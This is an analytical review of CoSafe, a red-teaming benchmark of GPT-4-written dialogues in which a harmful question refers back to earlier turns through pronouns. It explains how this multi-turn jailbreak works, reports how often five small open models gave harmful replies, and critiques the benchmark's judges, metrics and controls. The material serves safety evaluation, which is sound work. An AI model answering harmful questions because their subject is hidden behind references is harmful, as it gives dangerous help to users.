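# CoSafe: testing language model safety when a harmful question refers back to earlier turns

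## What CoSafe tests and how its dialogues were made

CoSafe is a set of 1,400 short dialogues for testing the safety of language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The dialogues end in a harmful question that refers back to earlier turns, often with words such as "it" or "that", so the question alone may not reveal its subject. In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave these dialogues to five openly available models and compared the replies with the same models' replies to the original questions, asked directly and without any earlier conversation.

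The seven authors worked at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and at Noah's Ark Lab, a research laboratory of the Chinese technology company Huawei. The preprint of *CoSafe* went online on 25 June 2024. Yu and colleagues published the paper in the main proceedings (pages 17494 to 17508) of EMNLP 2024, a large conference on language processing held in Miami that November.

### Safety training and words that refer back

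Developers give chat models extra training so that they decline harmful requests. In a common form of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to score answers, and the chat model is trained to earn high scores (Ji, Liu and colleagues, *BeaverTails*, 2023). The training is imperfect, and an input that gets a model to give an answer the training should have prevented is called a jailbreak. Red teaming means testing a model by playing the attacker to find such failures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report an attack success rate. This is usually the share of attempts that a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) counts as having produced a harmful reply. CoSafe also reports an attack success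 rate but defines it differently.

Coreference is when two expressions refer to the same thing, as "the bread" and "it" do in "Maria took the bread out because it had browned". It is common in conversation. *CoQA* (2018) is a dataset of conversations in which one person questions another about a passage of text. Of its questions, 49.7% contain an explicit marker such as "he" or "it", and another 19.8% depend on the earlier conversation without one. Only about 30.5% make sense alone. If models responded unsafely to harmful questions phrased this way, anyone could expose the weakness with an ordinary follow-up question.

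In a harmless example, a user wants to know the longest a sourdough starter can survive in the fridge without feeding. The user first asks what a starter is, and the assistant explains that it is a live culture of flour and water. The user then asks what happens to a starter that nobody feeds, and the assistant says that it turns grey and slowly weakens. Finally, the user asks, "How long could I leave it like that in the fridge?" This question can't be answered without the earlier turns, which show that "it" is the starter and "like that" means unfed.

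If the developer had trained the assistant never to discuss neglected sourdough, it would presumably refuse the question that names the starter, but it might still answer the one that says "it". Yu and colleagues suspected that models often make this mistake with harmful subjects. They do not work out a mechanism. One possible explanation is that refusals depend partly on alarming words in the latest message, and a question has fewer of these when its subject was named a turn or two earlier.

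Such an attack succeeds only if the model understands the reference well enough to give a harmful answer about the right thing and fails to refuse. A model that can't work out what "it" stands for would give a vague or irrelevant reply, which is unhelpful but safe. So a high harmful rate (in CoSafe, the share of replies that a moderation classifier labels harmful) doesn't indicate poor comprehension, while a low one could come from either good safety training or a failure to understand the reference.

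The last turn of each CoSafe dialogue is a complete harmful question once the reader fills in its references to earlier turns, and CoSafe evaluates only the reply to that turn. Summaries sometimes describe the harmful request as cut into pieces and spread over the turns, but that description fits other methods. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger multi-turn benchmark, mentions two of them: Jigsaw Puzzle, which breaks a harmful sentence into segments, and MRJ-Agent, which distributes a harmful task over a conversation.

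### From one question to three turns

CoSafe's source questions came from BeaverTails, a dataset of 333,963 annotated question-answer pairs built for safety research. Yu and colleagues took 100 prompts from each of its 14 harm categories, which include privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had collected red-team prompts from earlier dialogues between people and an AI assistant, including a set released by the AI company Anthropic, and had kept only the first question of each dialogue. CoSafe therefore builds artificial conversations around questions of a kind that once opened real ones. Because an opening question makes sense by itself, it can be used unchanged in the single-prompt condition, where the model receives only that question.

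CoSafe's harm categories come from BeaverTails, where they describe a question together with its answer, and one pair can fall under several. The same question may count as a privacy violation with one answer and as safe with another. In the larger BeaverTails release, 44.64% of the pairs are labeled safe. Yu and colleagues do not explain how they chose a category for a question without an answer. Some categories also overlap. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between the labels for discrimination and for hate speech, so a difference between CoSafe results for those two categories would be hard to interpret.

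Taking equal numbers of questions from each category ensures that rare subjects are well represented, but the overall average then doesn't reflect how often people ask about each subject or how much damage an answer could do. Each category also has only a hundred questions, so if half the replies in one were harmful, the 95% margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did most of the writing. Given a question, it generated two earlier exchanges that could have led up to it, including the assistant's replies, and rewrote the question to refer back to them while keeping its meaning. When GPT-4's safety mechanisms interfered, the researchers repaired the material by hand. They do not report how many items this affected. The number would be useful because GPT-4 probably refused more often in some categories than in others, so a difference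 between categories could come partly from who did the writing.

The dataset cost about $400 in GPT-4 fees, or 29 cents a dialogue, not counting the researchers' labour. Yu and colleagues list the expense as a limitation and propose fine-tuning an open model to generate more dialogues cheaply. Because GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the text, the format is uniform, but the 1,400 dialogues also share its writing patterns, and models may respond differently to dialogues written by people.

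### What the script holds fixed

GPT-4 wrote both sides of the earlier conversation. The model under test receives this history as though it had taken part in it and writes only the final reply.

There are good reasons to fix both sides of the dialogue in advance, as CoSafe does. Every model gets the same words, so a difference between two models cannot come from differences in the earlier conversation, and anyone can rerun the test. Words such as "it" also always have something to refer to. When a benchmark fixes only the user's messages, a later message may assume something that the assistant never said. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions over several turns, deals with this by having a language model adapt each planned message to the previous reply.

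Because the assistant's earlier replies are scripted, CoSafe does not test how the model would have handled those turns itself. A real assistant might have steered the conversation away at the second turn, or said something that made the last question pointless. *NC-Bench* (2026), a test of conversational skill that also scores only the next action in a fixed context, lists self-repair across turns and topic drift among the things such a design cannot capture. The scripted replies may also influence the model's final answer. In some of the dialogues that Yu and colleagues print as examples, the scripted assistant has already given a warning before the last question, and in one it has refused outright. A model might follow that caution, or the cooperative tone of other dialogues, and the published results do not distinguish these cases.

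In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took a middle course, fixing the user's messages but letting each model write its own replies over 25 turns. They chose everyday requests with predictable answers, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. One of them read 30 complete conversations to check that they were coherent, and found only mild inconsistencies. Harmful questions would be harder to script this way, because if the model refused partway through, the user's next message would not follow from its reply.

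Every dialogue also has three turns, so the model has to look back only two exchanges to find what a pronoun refers to. The fixed length keeps the dialogues comparable and limits the compute needed to run them, but it also means nobody can tell whether the risk grows as a conversation gets longer or as the pronoun gets further from its subject.

Yu and colleagues justify putting the harmful question last by comparing CoSafe with two older dialogue datasets, SaFeRDialogues and HH-RLHF. Those datasets typically open with the attack, which the researchers believe makes it easier for a model to detect. Putting the question last requires the model to keep track of the earlier turns and leaves only one reply to score. But no dialogue continues after the harmful question, so a model that would retract a bad answer when challenged gets the same score as one that would elaborate on it. A refusal also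 counts as a refusal even if the model would comply on a second attempt.

### How good the items are

A dialogue contains 10.22 sentences on average. If each of the three user turns is about one sentence long, the two scripted assistant replies total roughly seven sentences and make up most of the model's input.

The authors inspected 50 items and found 3 (6%) in which the rewritten question had changed its meaning or lost some of its force. They give no margin of error, but the standard Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 16%, or about 30 to 225 of the 1,400 dialogues. This interval assumes the 50 items were drawn at random, which the paper does not specify. A weakened question should make the dialogues look safer than they are. A changed meaning is worse for the comparison because the two conditions then use different questions, and the error could go in either direction.

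CoSafe also contains some near-duplicates. Song and colleagues compared its 1,400 underlying requests by semantic similarity, removed the near-duplicates and counted 961 distinct intents, though the exact figure depends on the threshold they set. CoSafe kept 69% of its items, which is not bad for the field, since none of the earlier multi-turn datasets in their comparison kept more than 76%. Still, an evaluator learns less from two near-copies of a question than from two different questions, and a margin of error that assumes 1,400 independent items will be too narrow.

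### The comparison that is missing

If a model answers harmfully more often in the dialogues than in the single-prompt condition, the pronoun is not the only possible cause. The dialogue adds context, which may make a request look innocent or may alert the model to where the conversation is heading. Yu and colleagues offer the richer context as one reason why some attacks fail. GPT-4 also reworded the question. One example in the paper's appendix names its harmful subject outright in the last question and refers back only to a fictional setting, so it hardly tests the effect of hiding the subject behind a pronoun.

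The sourdough question shows which conditions would separate these influences.

| Condition | Earlier turns | Last question | In CoSafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | What is the longest a sourdough starter can survive in the fridge without feeding? | yes |
| B | none | How long could I leave a sourdough starter unfed in the fridge? | no |
| C | scripted history | How long could I leave a sourdough starter unfed in the fridge? | no |
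| D | scripted history | How long could I leave it like that in the fridge? | yes |

If each letter also stands for the harmful rate in its condition, the total change breaks up as

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C).

The first bracket is the effect of rewording, the second that of context, and the third that of reference. CoSafe measures only their sum. Suppose the figures were 10% in A, 29% in C and 30% in D. The new wording and the conversation would then account for 19 of the 20 percentage points between A and D, and reference for only one. CoSafe would show only the 20-point rise, which could be mistaken for a serious weakness in handling coreference.

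Condition C is the most important control, and Yu and colleagues report none of this kind. It would not have been hard to make, because rewriting a context-dependent question so that it stands alone is an established task in language processing. *CoQAR* (2022) describes an earlier dataset, CANARD, in which human annotators rewrote some 40,500 questions this way. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, contains reference answers in which the pronouns are replaced by what they stand for.

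Peart and colleagues ran the same type of control on a different problem, whether assistants notice that a user is in distress. They placed five warning signs either together in one message or scattered across an otherwise identical conversation. Four of the six models met the standard set by mental health support workers in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, and in 3% to 6% when they were scattered. The scattering probably explains the drop, since nothing else changed. These figures don't measure the effect of coreference, but comparing C and D would follow the same logic.

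The closest CoSafe comes to this is a defence that Yu and colleagues tried on two of the models, in which the model spells out what the references stand for, restates the question in full and then replies. The restated question names its subject explicitly, but the defence also includes an instruction to reason step by step and a worked example that ends in a refusal, so any improvement could come from those additions.

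## How the replies were scored

Yu and colleagues used a classifier to label each reply harmful or harmless, asked three people to do the same for a sample, and used GPT-4 to score the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmful rate is based on the classifier's labels and CoSafe's attack success rate on GPT-4's judgments, so the two main figures for each model come from different judges.

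### The classifier

Ji and colleagues trained the classifier, beaver-dam-7b, on BeaverTails. It takes a question and an answer together and labels the pair harmful unless it is "risk-neutral", meaning it creates or promotes no risk in any of the 14 harm categories. A harmful question with a firm refusal therefore counts as harmless. A filter that scores the two texts separately might flag the same exchange because of the question's wording.

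The classifier learned from labels that people did not always agree on. In the larger BeaverTails release, crowdworkers agreed on whether a reply was safe 81.68% of the time. Ji and colleagues also compared the classifier with GPT-4 and human annotators on four models' replies to 140 harmful prompts. GPT-4's judgments were closer to the human annotators' than the classifier's were, and the three sets of judgments differed more on replies from the two models with weaker safety training. If the same holds for CoSafe, the harmful rates are least certain for the models with the highest rates.

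The classifier may also work better in one of CoSafe's two conditions than in the other. The single-prompt questions come from BeaverTails, so the classifier's training data may have included many of them, but GPT-4's reworded questions were new. The answers in the first BeaverTails release all came from Alpaca-7B, one of the five models in CoSafe, and averaged 61 words, whereas CoSafe allowed replies of up to 256 tokens (word pieces), or somewhat under 200 words. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how changes of attack, model and data affect safety judges, and CoSafe involves some of each.

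### Whole dialogue or last question

Yu and colleagues do not say whether the classifier received the whole dialogue or only the last question and the reply. This matters more here than in most benchmarks because the last question may have a pronoun in place of its subject. Suppose again that neglected sourdough is a forbidden subject, and that the classifier receives only "How long could I leave it like that in the fridge?" and the reply "Around two months, if the jar stays closed." Neither mentions sourdough, so the classifier would probably label the reply harmless, and the measured harmful rate in the dialogues would be too low.

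Giving the classifier the whole dialogue would solve this problem but create another. It was trained on single questions with answers, but a CoSafe dialogue has about ten sentences before the reply. The classifier might label a reply harmful because a scripted assistant turn discussed the subject in detail, or safe because one included a warning, even though the model under test wrote neither.

Some later researchers specify what the judge should consider. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) uses a scoring rubric with a separate level for replies that contain no harmful words but convey harmful content in the context of the full conversation. *TRACE* (2026) adapts Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that normally scores single messages, by giving it the full conversation and telling it to consider where the user's requests were heading.

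### The human check

The three annotators labelled replies to 100 randomly chosen dialogues, and Yu and colleagues report the results for three of the five models. They measured the annotators' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label, averaged over all replies. Chance agreement is the share that would match if the annotators assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

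The three kappa values were 0.6858, 0.6585 and 0.6865. If, for example, 30% of the labels were "harmful", two random labels would match 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). A kappa of 0.6858 would mean that pairs of annotators agreed on about 87% of replies, and that all three agreed on roughly 80%. Yu and colleagues call this substantial agreement, the usual term for values from 0.61 to 0.80. Landis and Koch proposed that scale in 1977 but gave no evidence for its boundaries.

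The classifier and the human annotators agreed on over 85% of replies, and their harmful rates were similar. The 85% is not corrected for chance. If the annotators labelled 15% of a model's replies harmful, a classifier that called every reply harmless would also agree with them 85% of the time. The similar harmful rates rule out such a classifier. They also make it unlikely that unresolved pronouns caused the actual classifier to miss most of the harmful replies, at least if the annotators read the whole dialogue. A smaller bias could remain, because if the two disagreed on 15 of 100 replies, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their harmful rates would be about eight percentage points.

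All the sampled items were dialogues, so this check does not cover the single prompts they were compared with. Classifier errors of equal size in both conditions would cancel out, but an error in only one would look like an effect of the dialogue.

### Scores from GPT-4

For each question, GPT-4 received the chat history and all five models' replies, and scored each reply for harmlessness. A separate prompt produced the helpfulness scores. The researchers shuffled the replies so that no model would benefit from its position in the list. The paper's main text gives the scale as 1 to 10, but the harmlessness prompt specifies whole numbers from 0 to 10, and one of the printed examples has a score of 0. Yu and colleagues classify replies that score below 5 as unsafe.

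Under the helpfulness prompt, replies score higher for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and completeness. This helps distinguish a model that offers a safe alternative from one that merely refuses. But a harmful reply can also score high, because a detailed answer to a harmful question can be very helpful to the person who asked it.

The harmlessness score also reflects helpfulness, because under its prompt a reply that is already safe should offer more helpful information. A curt refusal might therefore score 8 and a refusal with advice 10, although neither does any harm. GPT-4 can also be more lenient than the other judges. In one example from the paper, it gave a reply 6, too high to count as unsafe, but the classifier and the human annotators labelled it unsafe.

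Scoring five replies at once is cheaper than scoring them separately, but a reply's score may then depend on the other four. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested for this by sorting the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25. In harm labeling and short-answer grading, a new batch changed 11–22% of decisions for five small open models and 6–15% for four larger ones. Overall agreement with human labels barely changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

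Those batches held unrelated items and none of the judges was GPT-4, so the size of the effect in CoSafe is unknown. Shuffling evens out any advantage of position over many questions, but an individual score can still depend on the reply's position and the replies around it. This can affect CoSafe's attack success rate, which counts changes in individual scores.

### An attack success rate that counts drops

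Call GPT-4's harmlessness score s for the reply in the single-prompt condition and d for the reply in the dialogue. Then

CoSafe's attack success rate = (number of items with d < s) / (number of items).

Any drop in the score counts as a success, as a caption in the appendix explains. The main text describes the measure more loosely, as a "proportion of decrease".

The usual rate is the share of attempts that get a reply judged harmful, so it depends only on the reply to the attack. CoSafe's rate depends on whether the score is lower in the dialogue than when the question is asked alone, so a drop from 10 to 9 counts as much as a drop from 10 to 0. In an invented example, ten questions all get safe replies that score 9 when asked alone, and the scores in the dialogues are as follows.

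| Number of items | Score alone | Score in dialogue | Success for CoSafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 10 | no |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | yes |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | no |

CoSafe's attack success rate is 30% here, even though the mean score rises from 9 to 9.2 and no reply is unsafe. The usual rate, which counts replies scoring below 5 as harmful, is zero. A reader who took the 30% in the usual sense would wrongly think that three of the ten dialogues had produced harmful replies. CoSafe's rate can also understate harm. It is zero for a model whose replies all score 1 in both conditions, even though the usual rate for that model is 100%.

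Counting only drops also turns random scoring noise into a positive rate. Suppose that the dialogue makes no difference, and that GPT-4 gives every reply a 9 with probability 80% and an 8 or a 10 with probability 10% each. Two independent scores then match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66%. The other 34% splits evenly between drops and rises, so CoSafe would report an attack success rate of 17%. In general, noise alone gives a rate of (1 − t)/2, where t is the probability of a tie. These probabilities are invented, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the real noise, but a modest amount would be enough to produce the lowest rate in the paper, 13.9%.

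Language models vary as judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that their verdicts on repeated trials were 86% consistent at temperature 1, a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that ten scores drawn for each reply fluctuated with the random seed. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale and often tied, which would reduce the number of false drops in CoSafe. Yu and colleagues do not report the temperature for GPT-4. The chat models' replies can also vary, so a model might refuse both times but word the second refusal less well.

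One correction would be to subtract the share of rises from the share of drops. If the dialogue had no effect, the result would be close to zero, because noise produces about as many rises as drops. In the ten-item example it would be minus 20 percentage points, because more scores rose than fell. Another option would be to score the same single-prompt replies twice and use the share of scores that drop as a baseline. Yu and colleagues report neither figure, so the harmful rate and the mean harmlessness scores are better evidence of whether a model became less safe.

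### The harmlessness prompt on other attacks

In November 2026, Wan and colleagues reused CoSafe's harmlessness prompt with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as one of eight judges scoring the same 2,080 replies. The replies came from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two of CoSafe's five models, and responded to harmful requests under two attacks that don't involve coreference. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 replies to the first attack by hand and counted 48 as successes for the attacker. The table compares the judges with those labels, and its last two columns give the usual attack success rate for each model.

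| Judge | Kappa | Missed successes | False alarms | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.69 | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.21 | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 0.65 | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
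| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 0.76 | 10 | 12 | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, CoSafe's prompt | 0.71 | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |

CoSafe's prompt did fairly well. It identified 41 of the 48 successful attacks, and its kappa of 0.71 was the fourth highest of the eight. But 24 of the 65 replies it flagged were not successful attacks, so it overstated the attack success rate by about a third. These comparisons depend on one person's labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point and not as the truth.

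The test also differs from CoSafe's own procedure. The prompt asks for five scores, one for each of the five models CoSafe tested. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single reply, averaged the five scores, and counted a mean below 5 as a success. Averaging can reduce some noise, and no other model's reply could influence the score. The requests were also single questions, with no pronouns to resolve. The kappa of 0.71 therefore supports using the prompt to sort replies into safe and unsafe, but provides little evidence about whether a one-point drop is meaningful.

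The scores in this test clustered at 0 and 10, so moving the cutoff barely changed the result. If CoSafe's scores had clustered the same way, ties would have been common and small random drops rare, making its attack success rate more trustworthy. But Wan and colleagues slightly shortened the prompt, and the version they print lacks the request for more helpful information from replies that are already safe. That request might spread out scores near the top of the scale, where a small difference between two refusals would count as a successful attack.

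They also found that the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. Llama-2 and Llama-3 hardly differ by the human labels. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look about twice as vulnerable as Llama-2, while the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3. The difference under HarmBench was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation scores a reply without the question, and 32 of the 34 Llama-3 replies it wrongly flagged were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful replies, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation.

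The eight judges did not include beaver-dam-7b, so the study doesn't show whether CoSafe's own classifier tends to err toward labeling replies harmful or safe. All eight found the second attack more effective than the first by at least 58 percentage points. The choice of judge could therefore explain a gap of a few points between two of CoSafe's models, but probably not a gap of several dozen.

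## What happened to the five models

*CoSafe* tested five models, Alpaca-7b, LLaMA2-Chat-7b, LLaMA3-Instruct-8b, ChatGLM3-6b and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. All are small, with roughly 6 to 8 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). Researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca on Meta's first LLaMA model and gave it little safety training. Meta released LLaMA2-Chat and LLaMA3-Instruct. ChatGLM3 came from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and Mistral from the French company Mistral AI.

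These models came out between March 2023 and April 2024, so the results describe a sample of the small open models available in 2024. For newer models, *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of this kind as partly mitigated, while *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reports that unsafe replies still become more common as a dialogue goes on.

Yu and colleagues put each dialogue into the input format of the model being tested. They limited the input to 512 tokens and the reply to 256.

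### Harmful replies

| Model | Harmful rate, question alone | Harmful rate, in dialogue | Change in points | CoSafe's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 53.5% | +18.8 | 31.6% |
| LLaMA2 | 14.5% | 39.4% | +24.9 | 56% |
| LLaMA3 | 34.9% | 11% | −23.9 | 30.5% |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% | +6.1 | 15.2% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% | −1.3 | 13.9% |

The harmful rate rose in three models and fell in two. The unweighted mean, which Yu and colleagues do not report, rose from 21.6% to 26.5%, but it depends heavily on which models are included. Without LLaMA2 it barely changes (from 23.4% to 23.3%), and without LLaMA3 it rises from 18.3% to 30.4%. Five models are too few to establish how the dialogues affect models in general.

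With 1,400 questions in each condition, chance could produce a difference of two or three points. Mistral's fall of 1.3 points, about 18 replies, is within that range, so its rate of harmful replies may not have changed. The other four changes are too large to be due to chance. ChatGLM3's rate nearly doubled from a low starting point, an increase of about 85 replies.

The paper's abstract gives only the highest and lowest attack success rates, 56% for LLaMA2 and 13.9% for Mistral. The 56% counts drops in LLaMA2's harmlessness score, not harmful replies, which made up 39.4% of its replies in the dialogues. Attack success rate also doesn't show whether a model's harmful rate rose or fell. Alpaca and LLaMA3 have almost the same attack success rate, but the harmful rate rose by 19 points in Alpaca and fell by 24 in LLaMA3.

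### GPT-4's scores

The appendix gives GPT-4's average scores for each model. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Harmlessness, alone | Harmlessness, in dialogue | Helpfulness, alone | Helpfulness, in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.37 | 5.23 | 3.6 | 4.39 |
| LLaMA2 | 8.54 | 4.64 | 7.76 | 3.64 |
| LLaMA3 | 6.84 | 7.36 | 6.37 | 5.98 |
| ChatGLM3 | 9.17 | 9.16 | 7.73 | 7.99 |
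| Mistral | 8.85 | 9.13 | 7.96 | 8.41 |

Only LLaMA2 clearly got worse on harmlessness. Alpaca, LLaMA3 and Mistral improved, and ChatGLM3 did not change. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion that models are less safe in these dialogues.

LLaMA2's drop is much too large to be scoring noise. Its mean score fell by 3.90 points across all items, but only 56% of the items scored lower in the dialogue. Those items must have lost an average of at least 3.90 / 0.56, or about 7 points each, and more if any other scores rose. CoSafe's attack success rate would count even a one-point drop, but most of the drops it counted for LLaMA2 must have been far larger.

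For Alpaca, the classifier found many more harmful replies in the dialogues, but GPT-4 scored the replies as less harmful on average. Both results could be right, because the harmful rate only counts harmful replies, while the mean also reflects how harmful they are. If four terrible replies improved from 1 to 4 while two acceptable ones fell from 6 to 4, there would be more harmful replies but a higher mean score.

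The judges may also have disagreed. GPT-4's harmlessness prompt gives some credit for helpful information, and Alpaca's helpfulness rose by 0.79, nearly as much as its harmlessness. GPT-4 also saw all five models' replies together, so Alpaca's may have looked better next to LLaMA2's, which had become much worse. Judges often disagree on borderline replies. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 hand-labelled replies but split on 39 of the 48 successful attacks. It isn't possible to tell from Alpaca's published averages which explanation is correct.

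ChatGLM3 shows a smaller discrepancy of the same kind. Its harmful rate rose by 6.1 percentage points. If each additional harmful reply had scored eight points lower on harmlessness, the mean would have fallen by about half a point, but it fell by only 0.01. Either GPT-4 rated these replies as less harmful than the classifier did, or other replies improved enough to offset them.

### Poor replies from LLaMA2

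The LLaMA2 results are the paper's strongest evidence that the dialogues make a model less safe, because both measures agree and the change is large. But LLaMA2's helpfulness also fell from 7.76 to 3.64, the lowest score of the five models in the dialogues.

A successful attack doesn't necessarily lower the helpfulness score, since a detailed harmful answer can still score well. More refusals are not a good explanation for a lower score either. When LLaMA2 received the questions alone, its replies were mostly harmless and averaged 7.76 for helpfulness, so its ordinary refusals apparently scored well.

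LLaMA2's replies to the dialogues may have been poor in general, though this is an inference and not something the paper reports. Each chat model is trained with special markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. A mistake in these markers may affect a three-turn dialogue but not a single question. It can produce confused replies and also weaken refusals, because the model learned to refuse in conversations with the correct markers. Yu and colleagues state that they followed each model's format, but they publish neither the formatted inputs nor a test on harmless dialogues that would rule out such an error.

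Truncated input is another possible but less likely explanation. If the software removed everything after the first 512 tokens, a long dialogue could lose its final question. But the complete dialogues printed in the paper are all under about 160 words, well within the limit. Truncation should have affected few items, unless these examples are unusually short or a long system prompt took up much of the space.

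Confused replies alone would not fully explain the 25-point rise in LLaMA2's harmful rate, because the classifier should mostly count nonsense as harmless. Many of the replies probably were harmful, but it is unclear whether the references caused this or something went wrong in how the model received the dialogues. Running LLaMA2 on harmless three-turn dialogues would be a simple way to find out, because its helpfulness should stay high if the formatting works.

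### Why the harmful rate fell in two models

Yu and colleagues expected the dialogues to make models less safe, but the harmful rate fell in LLaMA3 and Mistral. They offer three reasons for this: the effect differs between harm categories, LLaMA3 refused more often, and the dialogues contain more context.

The charts show that the change in harmful rate varied by category. For example, the rate rose for discrimination and stereotypes and fell for sexually explicit content. The categories are equal in size, so the overall change is the average of the 14 category changes. The differences between categories show where the fall happened, but they don't explain why the average change was negative for LLaMA3 and positive for LLaMA2 on the same questions. LLaMA3's harmful rate was also lower in most categories, so a few unusual subjects cannot account for its overall fall.

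For Mistral, the category differences may be mostly noise. At a harmful rate of around 16%, two samples of 100 replies can differ by about ten percentage points by chance. With 14 categories, some rates would probably rise and others fall even if the dialogues had no effect.

The argument about refusals rests on LLaMA3's helpfulness score, which fell in most categories, and on what the researchers observed in its replies. The average score fell only from 6.37 to 5.98, which is still compatible with more refusals. LLaMA3's harmful rate fell by 24 percentage points, and if that 24% of replies accounted for the whole loss of helpfulness, each would have lost about 1.6 points, a plausible drop when a refusal replaces an answer. But lower helpfulness does not by itself indicate refusals, since LLaMA2's score fell ten times as far while its replies became more harmful. The researchers give no count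 of refusals. They could easily have made a rough one by searching the replies for stock phrases, as Wan and colleagues did with a list of 37.

Refusals cannot explain Mistral's result, because its helpfulness rose. Even for LLaMA3, they leave open why the model would refuse a harmful question more often if replacing the subject with a pronoun makes the question harder to recognise as harmful.

Extra context is the most promising of the three explanations because it could account for both LLaMA3's additional refusals and Mistral's better scores. The evidence for it is one example, in which Mistral's reply scored 1 for harmlessness when the question stood alone and 9 in the dialogue. But the scripted assistant in that dialogue had already warned about the danger before the last question, so the warning may have raised the score rather than the additional information about the subject. The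 researchers could have checked this with their existing data by comparing dialogues that contain a scripted warning or refusal with those that don't.

But all five models received the same context, and three of them had higher harmful rates. The explanation therefore needs a further claim, perhaps that LLaMA3 and Mistral made better use of the earlier turns. The paper does not test this. It also has no control that keeps the context and removes the reference, so its results cannot separate the effect of the context from the effect of the reference.

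None of the three explanations covers LLaMA3's starting point, which may matter more than anything in the dialogues. Its harmful rate for questions alone was 34.9%, more than twice LLaMA2's and slightly above that of Alpaca, which had far less safety training. *MUSE* (2025) reports an attack success rate of only 3.0% for Llama-3-8B, using a different set of plain harmful prompts and a different judge. The difference in prompts could account for much of this gap, because BeaverTails includes many questions that a model can answer in either a safe or a harmful way. But it can't explain why LLaMA3 did so much worse than LLaMA2 on identical questions. An error in how LLaMA3 received the single questions is again possible, and its harmlessness and helpfulness scores were the second lowest in that condition. If something like this made the 34.9% too high, much of LLaMA3's apparent improvement in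 the dialogues is not real.

LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 showed the two largest changes in the study, in opposite directions. Each has a suspicious result in one condition, LLaMA2 in the dialogues and LLaMA3 when the question was asked alone. A replication should begin with these two models.

### Two defences

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of making ChatGLM3 and Mistral safer in the dialogues. The first was a short safety instruction telling the model to keep its reply harmless if the request was unsafe and to answer properly if it was reasonable. The second was the step-by-step method, in which the model resolves the references and restates the question before replying.

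| Model | Defence | Harmful rate | Helpfulness | Loss in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | none | 13.5% | 7.99 | – |
| ChatGLM3 | safety instruction | 9.1% | 7.53 | 0.46 |
| ChatGLM3 | step by step | 9.7% | 7.32 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | none | 15.3% | 8.41 | – |
| Mistral | safety instruction | 10.4% | 7.69 | 0.72 |
| Mistral | step by step | 12.9% | 7.55 | 0.86 |

The safety instruction removed about a third of the harmful replies from both models, which is a good result for two sentences of text. The step-by-step method removed 28% of ChatGLM3's harmful replies and 16% of Mistral's, and it reduced helpfulness more. The two defences' results for ChatGLM3 are too close to show which worked better. Mistral improved by 2.4 points under the step-by-step method, which is about as much as chance could produce if the researchers ran all 1,400 dialogues.

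An instruction that does not mention references worked at least as well as the step-by-step method, which has the model write out what "it" refers to. This suggests that overlooking the reference was not the models' main problem, though it may still have played a role. ChatGLM3's harmful rate rose by 6.1 points in the dialogues, and the step-by-step method reduced it by 3.8 points, but the refusal in the method's worked example could have produced the same improvement.

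Token limits may also have put the step-by-step method at a disadvantage. Its template, including the worked example, is about 310 words, or roughly 400 tokens, so adding a dialogue of 120 to 150 words would often push the total past 512 tokens. The paper mentions no higher limit for this test, so the software may have cut off part of the input. The steps the model writes also count toward its 256 tokens of output and leave less room for the answer, which could lower the helpfulness score even when the model doesn't refuse.

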